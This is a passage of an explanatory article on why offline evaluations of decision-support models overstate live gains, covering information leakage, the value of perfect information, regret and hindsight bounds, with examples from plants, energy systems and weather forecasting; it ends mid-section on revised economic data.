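# Acting on model predictions that cannot be checked at decision time: counterfactual baselines and the gap between offline evaluation and live operation

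## What an operator knows when a recommendation arrives

People who run plants, power systems, hospital wards and trading desks increasingly work with recommenders, which are models that propose an action for an operator to accept, change or refuse. In *Analytics for the Optimization of the Soybean Oil Purification Process* (2026), for example, an interface shows plant operators recommended process settings every ten seconds, and the operators still make the decision. Developers often judge such models on past data and report how much money or energy the advice would have saved. The saving in live operation can be much smaller, largely because past data are a poor record of what anyone could have known when the decision was made.

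Shortly before a change of shift, an operator at a wastewater plant has two aeration plans, which set how much air the blowers push into the tanks where bacteria break down ammonium, and wants to know whether the difference between them matters. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) start from this situation in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*. They built a simulator that predicts ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and dissolved oxygen under each plan over the next 12 to 36 hours, and trained and tested it on two years of records from the Avedøre plant near Copenhagen.

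The operator knows the two plans, the sensor readings so far, and a forecast of inflow and temperature, but not the next day's actual inflow. The readings also have gaps (43% of the values in the Avedøre records are missing). In their what-if tests, Simethy and colleagues changed the aeration plan and kept the future inflow and temperature exactly as the plant later recorded them. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the plan, and they offer the simulator only as a tool for screening plans offline. But an operator using it before a shift would have to run it on a forecast, and the differences between plans in the tests don't include the effect of forecast error.

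### The steps of one decision

Decision time is the moment by which the operator must act. The information set is everything available to the model or the operator at that moment. It includes forecasts already issued but excludes late measurements, which are values measured, revised or published only after decision time.

1. Data arrive. Sensors report within seconds, laboratories within hours or days, and weather services send forecasts.
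2. The model predicts what will follow from the available actions and recommends one of them.
3. The operator acts, on the recommendation or against it.
4. Instruments or a laboratory measure the outcome of the action that the operator took.
5. Someone corrects the value, perhaps weeks later, because a laboratory repeated an assay or an engineer found that a sensor had drifted.

Offline evaluation means judging a recommender on recorded or simulated data, without letting it affect the real system. It often begins after the data have been corrected and the new figures have replaced the originals, so the row for Tuesday morning may contain numbers that nobody had until Thursday. In live operation, where the recommender's advice can change what happens in the real system, a recommendation made on Tuesday morning can use only the data that had arrived by then.

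One can write the information set down exactly. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) deals with predicting students' results from the logs of a learning platform, but its rule carries over to a plant. Fix a cutoff t. From every data source S keep only the records r whose timestamp τ(r) is no later than t:

S(≤t) = {r ∈ S : τ(r) ≤ t}

The evaluator removes records dated after the decision time t before joining or averaging anything. Then, for each group of inputs, the software finds the latest timestamp among the records used and halts the run if it is later than t. This check can miss errors because a timestamp may not show when a value became available. For example, a laboratory may stamp a result with the time the sample was drawn, even though the result came back a day later. If a timestamp does not establish whether a value was available by t, the strict version of the protocol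 leaves the field out unless the evaluator states an assumption about its availability.

### Why nobody can check the prediction in time

The simplest reason an operator cannot check a prediction is that the outcome has not happened yet. In *Multipath Adaptive Gated Bottleneck Latent ODE with Raman Data Fusion*, Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2026) forecast how mammalian cell cultures develop in bioreactors, the vessels in which manufacturers grow them to make medicines. A run lasts about two weeks and the forecast starts on day 3, so some forecasts reach about 11 days ahead. They start that early because quantities such as lactate can diverge sharply after day 4, when it may already be too late for an operator to rescue the run by changing the feed. Even with a better instrument, an operator on day 3 could not check a forecast of day-8 lactate.

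The first three days of data do not always show how a run will continue. Among the 38 runs that Peng and colleagues studied, several had nearly the same lactate values for the first few days and then diverged. Their method therefore gives several possible forecasts. It finds similar past runs, groups them and adapts a copy of the model to each group. Each forecast comes with a confidence score based on how well that copy reproduces the days already observed. The operator can check this fit, but it is weak evidence about the remaining days when runs look alike for three days and then diverge.

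In other cases the outcome already exists, but its measurement is not yet available. Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of wastewater pollution, is an extreme case. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Biochemical Oxygen Demand* describes a method in which a laboratory incubates the sample for five days at 20 °C in the dark and compares the dissolved oxygen before and after. Plants use the test to control their processes despite the five-day wait, which the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's training text *Biochemical Oxygen Demand* lists as a major disadvantage.

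Process plants deal with such delays by using soft sensors, which are models that estimate a hard-to-measure variable from easily measured ones. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, write the model as y = f(d, X), where y is the quality variable, X is the set of easily measured variables and d is unknown noise. They trace the approach to work by Weber and Brosilow in 1972, though the name became established only in the mid-1980s. Oil companies use soft sensors to estimate the composition of crude oil. In the bioreactors that Peng and colleagues studied, laboratory assays come only one to three times a day, and a soft sensor fills the gaps with estimates from Raman spectra, which measure how the culture scatters light.

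The same method is used outside plants. A laboratory needs 18 to 24 hours to find out whether lake water contains too much *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates sewage. The US Geological Survey's page *Nowcast* describes a system in Ohio that estimates the risk from quick measurements such as rainfall and water clarity, so the public gets a same-day advisory. In 2014 the system covered eight Lake Erie beaches and one river site.

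Peng and colleagues stress the difference between a soft sensor and a forecast, which affects how soon a prediction can be checked. A soft sensor estimates the present value, so the laboratory result that will confirm or refute it may already be pending. A forecast estimates a later value, for which no sample exists yet. Some systems do both, such as the model in FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *AI Tool Predicts E. coli Contamination in Real Time*, which estimates bacteria levels in near real time and up to a day in advance.

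The soft sensor's reading is itself a prediction, often from the same instruments, and it can fail without any visible sign, so it is not a reliable check on the recommendation. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, trained seven soft-sensor models on normal operation only and tested them in an environment based on a thickener in Nanjing, a large tank in which solids settle out of mining waste. One of them, a recurrent neural network, was almost exact on normal runs it had not seen. Under faults that hardly show in the raw signals, such as a failure in the dosing of the settling chemical, its average error was more than 800 times as large, and the other six models did about as badly.

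Zong and colleagues then added a correction layer that uses the delayed true values along with other evidence. It cut the error under the hidden faults by roughly a fifth. They estimate that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining take hours or days, and in the meantime the operator works with the biased estimate.

Nobody can observe what would have happened under an action that was not taken. Such an outcome is called a counterfactual. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With a new surgery she would have died after one year, but nobody can know this from watching her live. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually cite Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*, along with a 1974 paper by Donald Rubin. An operator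 can compare a morning forecast with the measured value by evening, and can get a result from an incubated bottle after five days, but can never measure the outcome of a plan that was not carried out.

In a period of changing ammonium levels, the wastewater simulator predicted more ammonium when Simethy and colleagues raised the oxygen setpoint by 0.2 and less when they lowered it by 0.2. Ordinarily, more oxygen should mean less ammonium, because the bacteria need oxygen to remove it. Simethy and colleagues point out that the effect of aeration depends on the state of the process, and they describe the simulator's responses as learned associations rather than causal guarantees. The prediction may be right for that period or it may be an artifact, and the plant's records cannot show which because the plant ran neither of the altered plans.

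Reported energy savings often rest on predictions of how much a plant would have used under different settings. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) studied a year of ten-minute records from the cooling plant of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. They used a model fitted to the same year's data to estimate how much energy slightly different temperatures and flows would have saved at each step. With only physical and safety limits in place, the estimated savings were 126.8 MWh. They fell to 82.1 MWh when Jadhav and Liu capped the savings in each interval at the energy the plant appeared to have wasted, and to 13.4 MWh when they also removed changes that were too small, too frequent or too unlike past operation. The meters could not record what the plant would have drawn with these changes, and Jadhav and Liu did not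 try them on the live system.

### The second chiller

A smaller, invented cooling plant illustrates these difficulties with exact numbers. Each morning, its operator decides whether to start a second chiller. Starting it costs 100 in any weather. Leaving it off costs 60 on a mild day and 200 on a hot one. The probability of a hot day is 0.3, and the plant measures the heat only at noon, long after the operator has decided.

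| | Mild day (probability 0.7) | Hot day (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Start the second chiller | 100 | 100 |
| Leave it off | 60 | 200 |

Suppose an operator has only these numbers in the morning and must decide what to do. If a vendor offers a recommender, the plant also needs to know how much it could save, and how much of the saving in the vendor's report would appear in live operation. A real operator would usually have a weather forecast as well. Jadhav and Liu mention control systems for data-center chiller plants that use forecasts of load and weather to decide, among other things, which machines should run. A forecast issued before the decision is part of the information set even if it turns out wrong, but the noon temperature is not, because it is measured after the decision.

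In the example, once the noon reading is in, anyone can look up in the table what the other action would have cost. Real plants have no such table, so an evaluator has to estimate that cost.

The evaluator can use the noon reading to score the decision afterwards. If the operator left the second chiller off and the day turned hot, the cost was 200, and the evaluator needs the reading to find this out. One hot noon does not show that the decision was unreasonable; judging that requires looking at many mornings. But the evaluator should not give the model the same reading as an input to the morning's recommendation, because the model would then pick the cheaper action on every day of the record, which it could not do on live mornings.

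Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available. For time-ordered data, *bioLeak* (2026) gives using a later laboratory measurement as a predictor as the most direct example, and preparing inputs with values estimated from future observations as a subtler one. Whether using a value is legitimate depends on the purpose and the time. Today's noon temperature can be used to score today's decision and as an input tomorrow morning.

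A reported gain is a difference between two costs, the cost with the recommender and the cost of a baseline, which is the course of action, observed or estimated, against which someone computes the gain. The delivered gain is what live operation saves compared with present practice, meaning what the operators do now without the recommender, including their own judgment. Four things can drive the two apart:

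- Late information enters when the evaluation gives the model values, like the noon temperature, that it would not have had at decision time.
- A baseline is wrong when it differs from present practice, for instance when the vendor assumes that the operator never starts the second chiller, though the operator already does so on mornings that feel warm.
- Errors in scoring untried actions arise when an estimate stands in for an outcome that nobody measured, and the estimate is off.
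- Uptake, the share of recommendations that operators carry out, is incomplete when the evaluation counts savings from advice that the operators refused or changed.

Late information nearly always makes the recommender look better than it is. The other three can make it look better or worse. For example, a baseline may be better than present practice, or an estimate may be too pessimistic about an action nobody tried. Operators who refuse some of the advice may also be refusing the bad part, in which case the plant saves more than if they had followed all of it.

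## How much a measurement that comes too late is worth

The noon reading in the chiller example would save the operator money if it arrived before the decision. An evaluation that lets a model use the reading anyway counts this saving as part of the model's gain. We can calculate the saving exactly, which shows how much such an evaluation can overstate the gain.

Write c(a, ω) for the cost of action a when the uncertain events turn out as ω, and I for the information set. A decision rule δ turns the contents of I into an action. The lowest expected cost attainable with I is

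V(I) = min E[c(δ(I), ω)], over all rules δ that use only I,

where E is the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. More information cannot raise V(I). Suppose a second information set contains everything in I and something more. An operator who has it can ignore the extra part and follow the best rule for I, so the best rule for the larger set costs the same or less. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, states this for a score that one wants to maximize, and adds that the best attainable score never falls when the set of permitted actions grows either.

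The result applies to the best decision rule and to the average across days. A model fitted to limited data may do worse with an extra input than without it, and even a good forecast will be wrong on some mornings and make those days more expensive.

A rule that an operator can deploy cannot depend on future information. In stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that deals with uncertain quantities, this requirement is called nonanticipativity. If the same information is available on two mornings, the rule must choose the same action on both, even if one day turns out hot and the other mild. In a sequence of decisions, the requirement applies to each one. A battery operator deciding at nine o'clock can use the prices known by then, but not the evening peak, which hasn't happened yet.

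This requirement is easy to break by accident. An optimizer given a recorded year of prices will charge the battery in the cheapest hours and discharge it in the most expensive ones, because it has access to the whole record. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) points out that such a solution is not admissible in the original problem, since each action may depend on the entire path of events.

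The expected value of perfect information is the difference between V(I) and the lowest expected cost when the operator knows ω before acting. The idea belongs to 1960s decision analysis, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer helped found with *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before the decision, and asked what the answer would be worth. In the example on cur.at, a company bids for a contract without knowing the lowest competing bid. Its best bid is about 966, for an expected profit of about 422. The clairvoyant's answer is worth the increase in expected profit from knowing the competing bid first.

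*The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) gives the same definition for planning problems and concludes that no survey or investigation of the uncertain events could be worth more than the expected value of perfect information. In textbooks such as Birge and Louveaux's *Introduction to Stochastic Programming* (2011), an operator who must act on probabilities has the here-and-now solution, and one who learns the outcome first has the wait-and-see solution. The expected value of perfect information is the difference between their expected costs. Dempster's *The Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1983) uses it to judge whether a planning model needs random quantities at all, since they make the model larger and slower to solve and are sometimes unnecessary.

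### The chiller with and without the noon reading

With the costs in the earlier table, leaving the second chiller off every day costs 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 102 on average. An operator who knows only these numbers should start it every morning and pay 100.

An operator who knew the noon heat in advance would leave the chiller off on mild days and start it on hot ones. The average cost would be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 28 a day.

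Now suppose a forecast arrives before the decision and is right on 80% of hot days and 80% of mild days. Four things can happen:

- On 24% of days the forecast is hot and the day is hot. The operator starts the chiller and pays 100.
- On 14% of days the forecast is hot but the day is mild. The operator pays 100 for a chiller that the plant did not need.
- On 56% of days the forecast is mild and the day is mild. The operator leaves the chiller off and pays 60.
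- On 6% of days the forecast is mild but the day is hot. The operator leaves the chiller off and pays 200.

The average cost is 24 + 14 + 33.6 + 12 = 83.6. Following the forecast is the best way to use it, because leaving the chiller off is cheaper only if the probability of a hot day is below 2/7, or about 29%. This probability is 0.06/0.62, about 10%, after a mild forecast and 0.24/0.38, about 63%, after a hot one.

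| What the operator knows in the morning | Best rule | Average daily cost | Gain over always starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities | Always start | 100 | 0 |
| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | Start if the forecast is hot | 83.6 | 16.4 |
| The noon heat | Start if the day will be hot | 72 | 28 |

An offline test that feeds the model the noon measurement will show a gain of 28 a day. In live operation the same model has only the forecast, and the gain is 16.4. The test therefore overstates the gain by 11.6, or about 70%, even though the arithmetic is correct and every cost in the record is real. If the plant has no forecast at all, the true gain is zero and the whole 28 comes from the late measurement.

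The size of the overstatement depends on the forecast's accuracy. If the forecast is right with probability q on both kinds of day, following it costs 130 − 58q. The cost is 72 for a perfect forecast and rises to 100 when q falls to about 0.52. With a less accurate forecast, the operator would do better to go back to starting the chiller every morning.

The value of a late measurement also depends on how close the decision was. With a 30% chance of heat, the two actions cost nearly the same on average (100 and 102), which is when knowing the weather helps most. If only 5% of days were hot, the operator would leave the chiller off and pay 67 on average, compared with 62 with perfect knowledge. A leaked noon reading could then add at most 5 to the reported gain. An evaluator who finds a late measurement in the inputs can make this calculation before deciding whether the results are still usable.

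### Real forecasts and better ones in two simulations

Two studies from 2026 report results both for forecasts that an operator could have had and for forecasts that contain later information. The first, *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control of Air-Conditioning Systems with Delayed Activation* (Bayer, Tempone and Wilkosz, 2026), is about a large air-conditioning system that takes an hour to warm up, so the controller has to start it before the need arises. During that hour the system uses energy without conditioning the air. There are no forecasts of indoor conditions, so Bayer and colleagues used outdoor weather instead. They assumed that the building needs air conditioning whenever the outdoor temperature is below 18 °C or above 25 °C, or the humidity is above 60%.

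They fitted a model of forecast errors to Berlin weather from 2021 to 2023 and tested the controller on 2024. Every six hours, the controller received the latest weather forecast, simulated 8,000 ways the weather might differ from it, planned twelve hours ahead and carried out the first six hours of the plan. The cost was $478 a day with the controller, about 0.41% less than the $480 a day with a system that is always on.

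Bayer and colleagues then replaced the forecasts with synthetic ones, made by averaging the weather actually recorded over a window of time. The cost fell to $464 a day, a saving of about 3.33%. This was eight times the saving with the original forecasts, but nobody could have had the synthetic ones at decision time.

The costs in the model help explain why ordinary forecasts helped so little. In the paper's examples, an hour of running costs 20, and an hour without a service that the weather makes necessary costs 2,000. Ignoring the warm-up and the small switching cost, turning the system off for an hour is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it is below 1%. Real forecasts seldom give that much certainty. The 2024 data also had few hours of comfortable weather, so there was little to save.

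Bayer and colleagues describe the synthetic-forecast experiment as a retrospective sensitivity analysis, not an evaluation of a deployable forecasting system. They add that it does not separate forecast error from the method's other approximations, such as the limited planning horizon and the weather model, so it does not establish that forecast error is the main limitation. Yet their conclusion suggests that forecast accuracy limits practical performance more than the control method does, an inference they had warned against. Both savings are calculated from a cost model with illustrative prices, and neither is a measured energy saving. The 3.33% figure is not the value of perfect information, because an averaged forecast still does not show the exact hour at which the weather changes.

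Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management*, simulated a community of 1,000 households in Rockhampton, Australia, with solar panels, wind turbines, a battery and hydrogen storage. A controller learned by trial and error in the simulation when to store and release energy. The researchers trained one version without forecasts and one with forecasts of the community's electricity demand from 1 to 72 hours ahead, and also ran a case with perfect demand forecasts. They used one year of hourly data and measured annual savings against running the community with no battery.

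| Information about future demand | Annual savings (A$) | Gain over no forecast (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,440 | 0 |
| Real forecasts | 2,766 | 326 |
| Perfect forecasts | 3,055 | 615 |

The real forecasts thus brought 53% of the gain that perfect ones did, compared with 59% in the chiller example. A report based on perfect forecasts would overstate the savings of the whole system by only about 10% (3,055 instead of 2,766), but the part due to forecasting by almost 90% (615 instead of 326). A buyer who already owns the battery and is considering paying for forecasts needs the second comparison. The forecasts are worth about 33 Australian cents per household per year, and Atef and colleagues doubt that this would cover the cost of a dedicated forecasting system.

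The forecasts were poor. The typical error one hour ahead was 239 kW, against an average demand of 469 kW, and at 6 and 12 hours ahead the forecasts were less accurate than predicting the average. They still helped, which is a little surprising. Atef and colleagues suggest that the controller may have learned to ignore the bad forecasts, but they did not test this.

The paper describes its results as a proof of concept. Each learned controller was trained only once, and training again with different random numbers might change the ranking. The data cover only one year, and the paper says that someone still needs to confirm that the forecasting data and the test data were properly separated in time. It presents the perfect-forecast case as an upper bound that nobody could deploy. That case may not be a true upper bound, because a learned controller may not make the best use of what it knows,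 and this one had perfect knowledge of demand but not of future sun, wind or prices.

### What a hindsight reference is good for

A hindsight reference is the best result attainable if the late measurements had arrived in time. Nobody can deploy it, but it sets a bound, because no deployable rule with the same actions can have a lower expected cost. If present practice is already close to that bound, no recommender can improve on it much. For the chiller plant, a vendor who promises to save more than 28 a day compared with always starting cannot deliver that saving.

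The distance between a method and the bound is called regret, and it has two parts. For a rule δ that uses the information set I, with V\* for the expected cost under perfect information,

regret = [V(I) − V\*] + [cost of δ − V(I)].

The first part is irreducible because no rule that uses only I can avoid it, while the second is reducible because a better rule would remove it. An operator who has the 80% forecast but ignores it and starts the chiller every morning has a regret of 28, of which 11.6 is irreducible and 16.4 reducible. An operator without a forecast who does the same also has a regret of 28, all of it irreducible. Their costs are the same, but only the first operator is making a mistake. Regret is irreducible only for a given information set, so the second operator could still reduce it by buying a forecast.

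Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, prove a version of this split for a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is dear. Let p be the actual prices, v the expected prices given what the operator knows before bidding, Π\*(·) the highest profit attainable at given prices, and J(v, z) the profit of the chosen schedule z at prices v. Then

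expected regret = E[Π\*(p) − Π\*(v)] + E[Π\*(v) − J(v, z)].

This works because a fixed schedule's profit changes in proportion to prices. The average profit of a schedule chosen in advance is therefore its profit at the expected prices v, and the operator does best by choosing the schedule with the highest profit at v. The first term is the same for every forecasting method, so methods differ only in the second.

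Mukherjee and Panda compared forecasting methods on 1,158 days of the Indian day-ahead electricity market. With perfect foresight, a one-megawatt battery with four hours of storage would have earned 6.67 million rupees a year. Using the previous day's prices as the forecast earned 414,000 rupees less, and using an average of three statistical forecasts earned 243,000 less. On these data, therefore, at most about 243,000 rupees of the shortfall was unavoidable with the information available at the time, and at least 171,000 of the shortfall from using the previous day's prices was avoidable.

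The crude method still earned 94% of the perfect-foresight profit. Mukherjee and Panda show that adding the same amount to every price hardly matters for a battery that ends the day as full as it began, so a forecast can get the general price level wrong and still lead to a good schedule if it gets the pattern of prices over the day right. By contrast, the chiller rule that follows the forecast costs 16% more than the hindsight reference and cannot be improved without more information. A method's distance from the bound therefore depends on how hard its task is to predict as well as on how good the method is.

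In many studies the two parts are hard to separate. In *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts*, Koepele, Wallington and colleagues (2026) sized solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and a heat store for a building at ETH Zürich. The usual planning method assumes that the operator knows the whole year's weather and demand in advance. When they ran the resulting design with a controller that had only 24 hours of imperfect, artificially generated forecasts, it cost 14.7% more than estimated. Choosing the sizes with this controller in mind reduced the excess to 13.1%.

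A better controller might recover some of the remaining 13.1%. Koepele and colleagues point out that theirs treats each forecast as certain and does not hedge against errors. The study also shows that a planner who assumed perfect foresight would have bought too large a battery, too few solar panels and, when forecast errors were large enough, too small a heat store. As the errors grew, the best designs had smaller batteries, and with large errors most had almost none, because a battery is less valuable to an operator who does not know when to charge it.

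The bound also depends on which actions the evaluator allows. Alzahrani tested this in a synthetic stock market that switches between hidden states such as growth and crisis. Perfect knowledge of the state raised an investor's ratio of return to risk by 0.07 when the investor could only switch between two portfolios, but the uncertainty was 0.08, so the true gain may be zero. When the investor could choose separate weights for each state, the gain was 0.28. The uninformed investor in both comparisons could hold only a fixed mix of the two portfolios, so some of the 0.28 may come from the freer choice of weights rather than the knowledge. An evaluator who finds that perfect information is worth little should check whether the allowed actions let the recommender use it.

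### Charging for the use of the future

A hindsight reference can be so far below anything attainable that it is little help in judging a particular method. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes a remedy in which the evaluator still lets an imaginary decision-maker see the future but imposes a penalty for using that information. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) credits the idea to Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) and, independently, to Rogers.

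The penalty must average zero for every rule that does not look ahead. It then leaves the average performance of deployable rules unchanged, so the result is still a bound on what they can achieve, but looking ahead no longer helps as much. A penalty that averages less than zero for rules that do not look ahead also gives a valid bound, but a looser one.

Suppose that, in the chiller example without a forecast, leaving the chiller off carries a surcharge of 42 on mild days and a refund of 98 on hot days. An operator who cannot see the future breaks even on average, since 0.7 × 42 = 0.3 × 98 = 29.4. Leaving the chiller off now costs 60 + 42 = 102 on a mild day and 200 − 98 = 102 on a hot one. Knowing the weather no longer helps, so even a clairvoyant starts the chiller every day and pays 100. The bound has risen from 72 to 100, which is exactly the cost of the best deployable rule.

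*Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) calls this the ideal penalty. It exactly cancels the extra profit from future information. Calculating it generally requires already knowing the solution to the problem, so in practice evaluators use an approximation. With a surcharge and refund half as large, leaving the chiller off would cost 81 on mild days and 151 on hot ones. The clairvoyant would pay 0.7 × 81 + 0.3 × 100 = 86.7 on average, which is a weaker bound than 100 but much better than 72.

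Bayer and colleagues used this method to check their air-conditioning controller on a simulated 24-hour problem. They built the penalty from the controller's own estimates of future cost. The penalized bound was 343.8 and the controller's average cost was 344.3, a gap of 0.14%. The standard error of the gap was about 0.6% of the cost, larger than the gap. They treat the result as a diagnostic, not a proof, because they had to approximate part of the penalty numerically. It is still good evidence that the controller was close to the best possible for that problem.

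That controller used a more detailed calculation, with 512,000 simulated weather paths instead of the Berlin test's 8,000, so the result does not carry over directly. It also assumes that the weather behaves as it does in the model. But a very small reducible part is consistent with a saving of only 0.41%, because if the forecasts are too uncertain to justify the risk of turning the system off, even the best rule will leave it running most of the time.

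## Inputs measured, revised or published after the decision

Late measurements are harder to spot in real evaluations than in the chiller example, where a noon reading clearly does not belong in a morning decision. In real evaluations, they usually replace something the operator did have, such as a weather forecast or a first estimate of yesterday's demand. This happens in four main ways, and it accounts for anywhere from almost none to a large part of the reported gain.

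### Observed weather instead of a forecast

Many electricity demand models use the temperature of the hour they are predicting, but at decision time only a forecast of that temperature exists. Researchers call a prediction ex ante if it uses the weather forecast available at the time, and ex post if it uses the weather a station recorded afterwards. An ex post prediction shows how well a model translates weather into demand. Like the wastewater tests that used the recorded inflow, it leaves out the effect of forecast error.

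In *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting*, Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021) reviewed roughly 220 papers on predicting electricity demand on the low-voltage grid, from local substations to individual homes. The vast majority used observed weather, and only three used weather forecasts. Haben and colleagues expect the reported accuracy to be too optimistic, but do not estimate by how much.

It is easy to use observed temperatures by mistake where the model should have forecasts, because an archive of observations has a temperature column for the same hours and old forecasts are often harder to obtain. Sometimes the observed weather is also from the wrong place. One popular dataset, from an Irish trial of smart meters, does not give the locations of the homes, so many researchers used the weather in Dublin or a national average.

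One of the three papers with forecasts, *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues, 2018), lets us measure the effect. It predicts demand up to four days ahead on 100 feeders in Bracknell, a town in southern England. A feeder is a cable that supplies a group of customers, here typically about 45 homes. The researchers ran each model without temperature, with the temperature forecast issued at seven each morning, and with the temperatures a nearby station later recorded. The table gives the average percentage error of three of their models over 53 days in autumn 2015. The autoregressive models predict demand from its own recent values.

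| Model | No temperature | Forecast temperature | Observed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, with a yearly cycle | 14.64 | 15.36 | 15.16 |
| Autoregressive, without a yearly cycle | 14.65 | 20.17 | 20.03 |
| Yearly cycle, not autoregressive | 15.42 | 15.16 | 15.39 |

Using observed instead of forecast temperatures lowered the models' error by at most 0.2 percentage points, and raised it slightly for two of the five models tested. Especially good weather forecasts don't explain this small difference, because the forecasts' own error grew from 9% on the first day to 16% on the fourth.

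The late measurements made little difference because temperature was not much use for predicting demand. British homes generally lack air conditioning, so demand doesn't rise in hot weather, and the time of year predicted demand better than temperature did. Haben and colleagues suggest that the model without a yearly cycle used temperature as a proxy for the season and learned a relationship that did not hold.

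Results from one town in one autumn may not apply elsewhere. The review by Haben and colleagues also mentions a study of local transformers in which temperature accounted for about half the variation in demand, so an error in the temperature forecast could matter a great deal there. In a study of ten buildings, predicted temperatures gave smaller errors than observed ones at the longer horizons. An evaluator without an archive of old forecasts can still run the model once with observed weather and once with no weather data. If the two results are nearly the same, as in Bracknell, the source of the temperatures hardly matters, and the simplest solution is to leave them out.

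### Reanalysis instead of the real-time estimate

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Instruments don't cover the whole atmosphere, so weather centers combine a recent short forecast with the available observations. This procedure is called data assimilation, and the resulting estimate is called an analysis. A reanalysis repeats the procedure for past decades with a single version of the weather model, which makes the record more consistent. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is a reanalysis with hourly values from 1940 onwards. Developers of AI weather models generally train their models on ERA5 and often test them on it too.

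ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 and from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC, so its estimate for midnight uses observations made as late as 09:00. In live operation, the window ends only three hours after the forecast's starting time, as *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) points out. A test that starts a forecast from ERA5's midnight estimate therefore gives the model up to six extra hours of observations. A check of timestamps would not find them, because the whole estimate is stamped midnight.

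The operational analysis for midnight is not available at midnight either. ECMWF releases its forecasts between 5.75 and 7 hours after their start time. An operator who decides at five in the morning still has to rely on an earlier run, so a replay that uses the midnight run includes information the operator did not have, even though it contains no reanalysis.

The longer window seems to give GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, a modest advantage. Its developers compared forecasts that started at midnight or noon with forecasts that started at 06:00 or 18:00, when ERA5 also uses observations from only the next three hours. According to Rasp and colleagues, the errors differed by up to 5%. The windows also make the scores of AI models zigzag every six hours. Between midnight and 06:00, a model only has to imitate the weather model behind ERA5. Between 06:00 and noon, the forecast crosses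 into the next window, where new observations have corrected the estimate, so the model has to predict the correction as well.

Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather scored very similarly whether their forecasts started from ERA5 or from operational analyses. The more recent *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI weather models on the year 2025 with both kinds of starting data, reports a larger gap. For temperature two meters above the ground, the FuXi model's error one day ahead was 0.71 K with ERA5 and 0.87 K with operational data. All seven models with surface forecasts did worse with operational data, by 16% to 27%. Ten days ahead, FuXi's error was 2.31 K with either, and most of the other models differed by no more than about 2%. Aurora, a Microsoft model fine-tuned on operational data, did 19% better with operational data than with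 ERA5.

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops systematically when models switch from reanalysis to operational data, but some of their own results don't fit this. The height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly five and a half kilometers up, is a standard measure of large-scale weather. In forecasts of this height one day ahead, none of the seven models did worse with operational data, and FengWu's error fell by about a tenth.

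The scoring target probably explains much of the difference. The benchmark scored each forecast against the dataset it started from, either ERA5 or the operational analyses. The two datasets differ in temperature near the ground, and that mismatch alone lowers the measured accuracy of a model trained to reproduce ERA5 when it is scored against operational analyses, even if it has the same observations. After ten days, ordinary forecast errors are large enough to hide most of the mismatch.

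Tropical cyclones provide a cleaner test because Li and colleagues scored both sets of forecasts against the storms' observed positions. One day ahead, five of the seven models placed the storms slightly more accurately when they started from operational data. FuXi did clearly worse from operational data, with an average error of 78 km instead of 57 km. The extra hours of observations therefore gave no general advantage here, although the comparison may favor models fine-tuned on operational data.

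A different gap in the same benchmark may matter more to someone running a plant. The models' one-day-ahead errors were 2.3 to 2.7 K when measured against thermometer readings from more than 10,000 weather stations, around three times as large as their errors against ERA5. ERA5 differed from the stations by about 2.1 K. It describes grid cells some 30 kilometers wide, and the temperature at a particular cooling tower can be quite different. An offline evaluation that takes both its inputs and its outcomes from ERA5 leaves out this error.

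Testing a model on operational analyses is closer to practice, but the results can go out of date when the supplier changes how it produces the analyses, even if the change improves them. In 2026 ECMWF upgraded the forecasting system that produces its analyses. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports a two-month trial before the change. ECMWF's conventional forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, which had not been fine-tuned, did about as well as before. GraphCast, Aurora and version 1.1 of ECMWF's own AI model all got worse, because fine-tuning had made them more sensitive to the exact kind of analysis they start from. ECMWF stopped running the external models and fine-tuned the next version of its own model partly on data from a prototype of the upgraded system.

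### Revised figures instead of first releases

Statistical offices and grid companies often publish an early figure and revise it later. Databases tend to keep only the latest version, filed under the date of the period it describes.

The classic example comes from monetary policy. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), the economist Athanasios Orphanides examined the Taylor rule, a formula for the interest rate that a central bank should set. With all quantities in percent, it is

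interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap.

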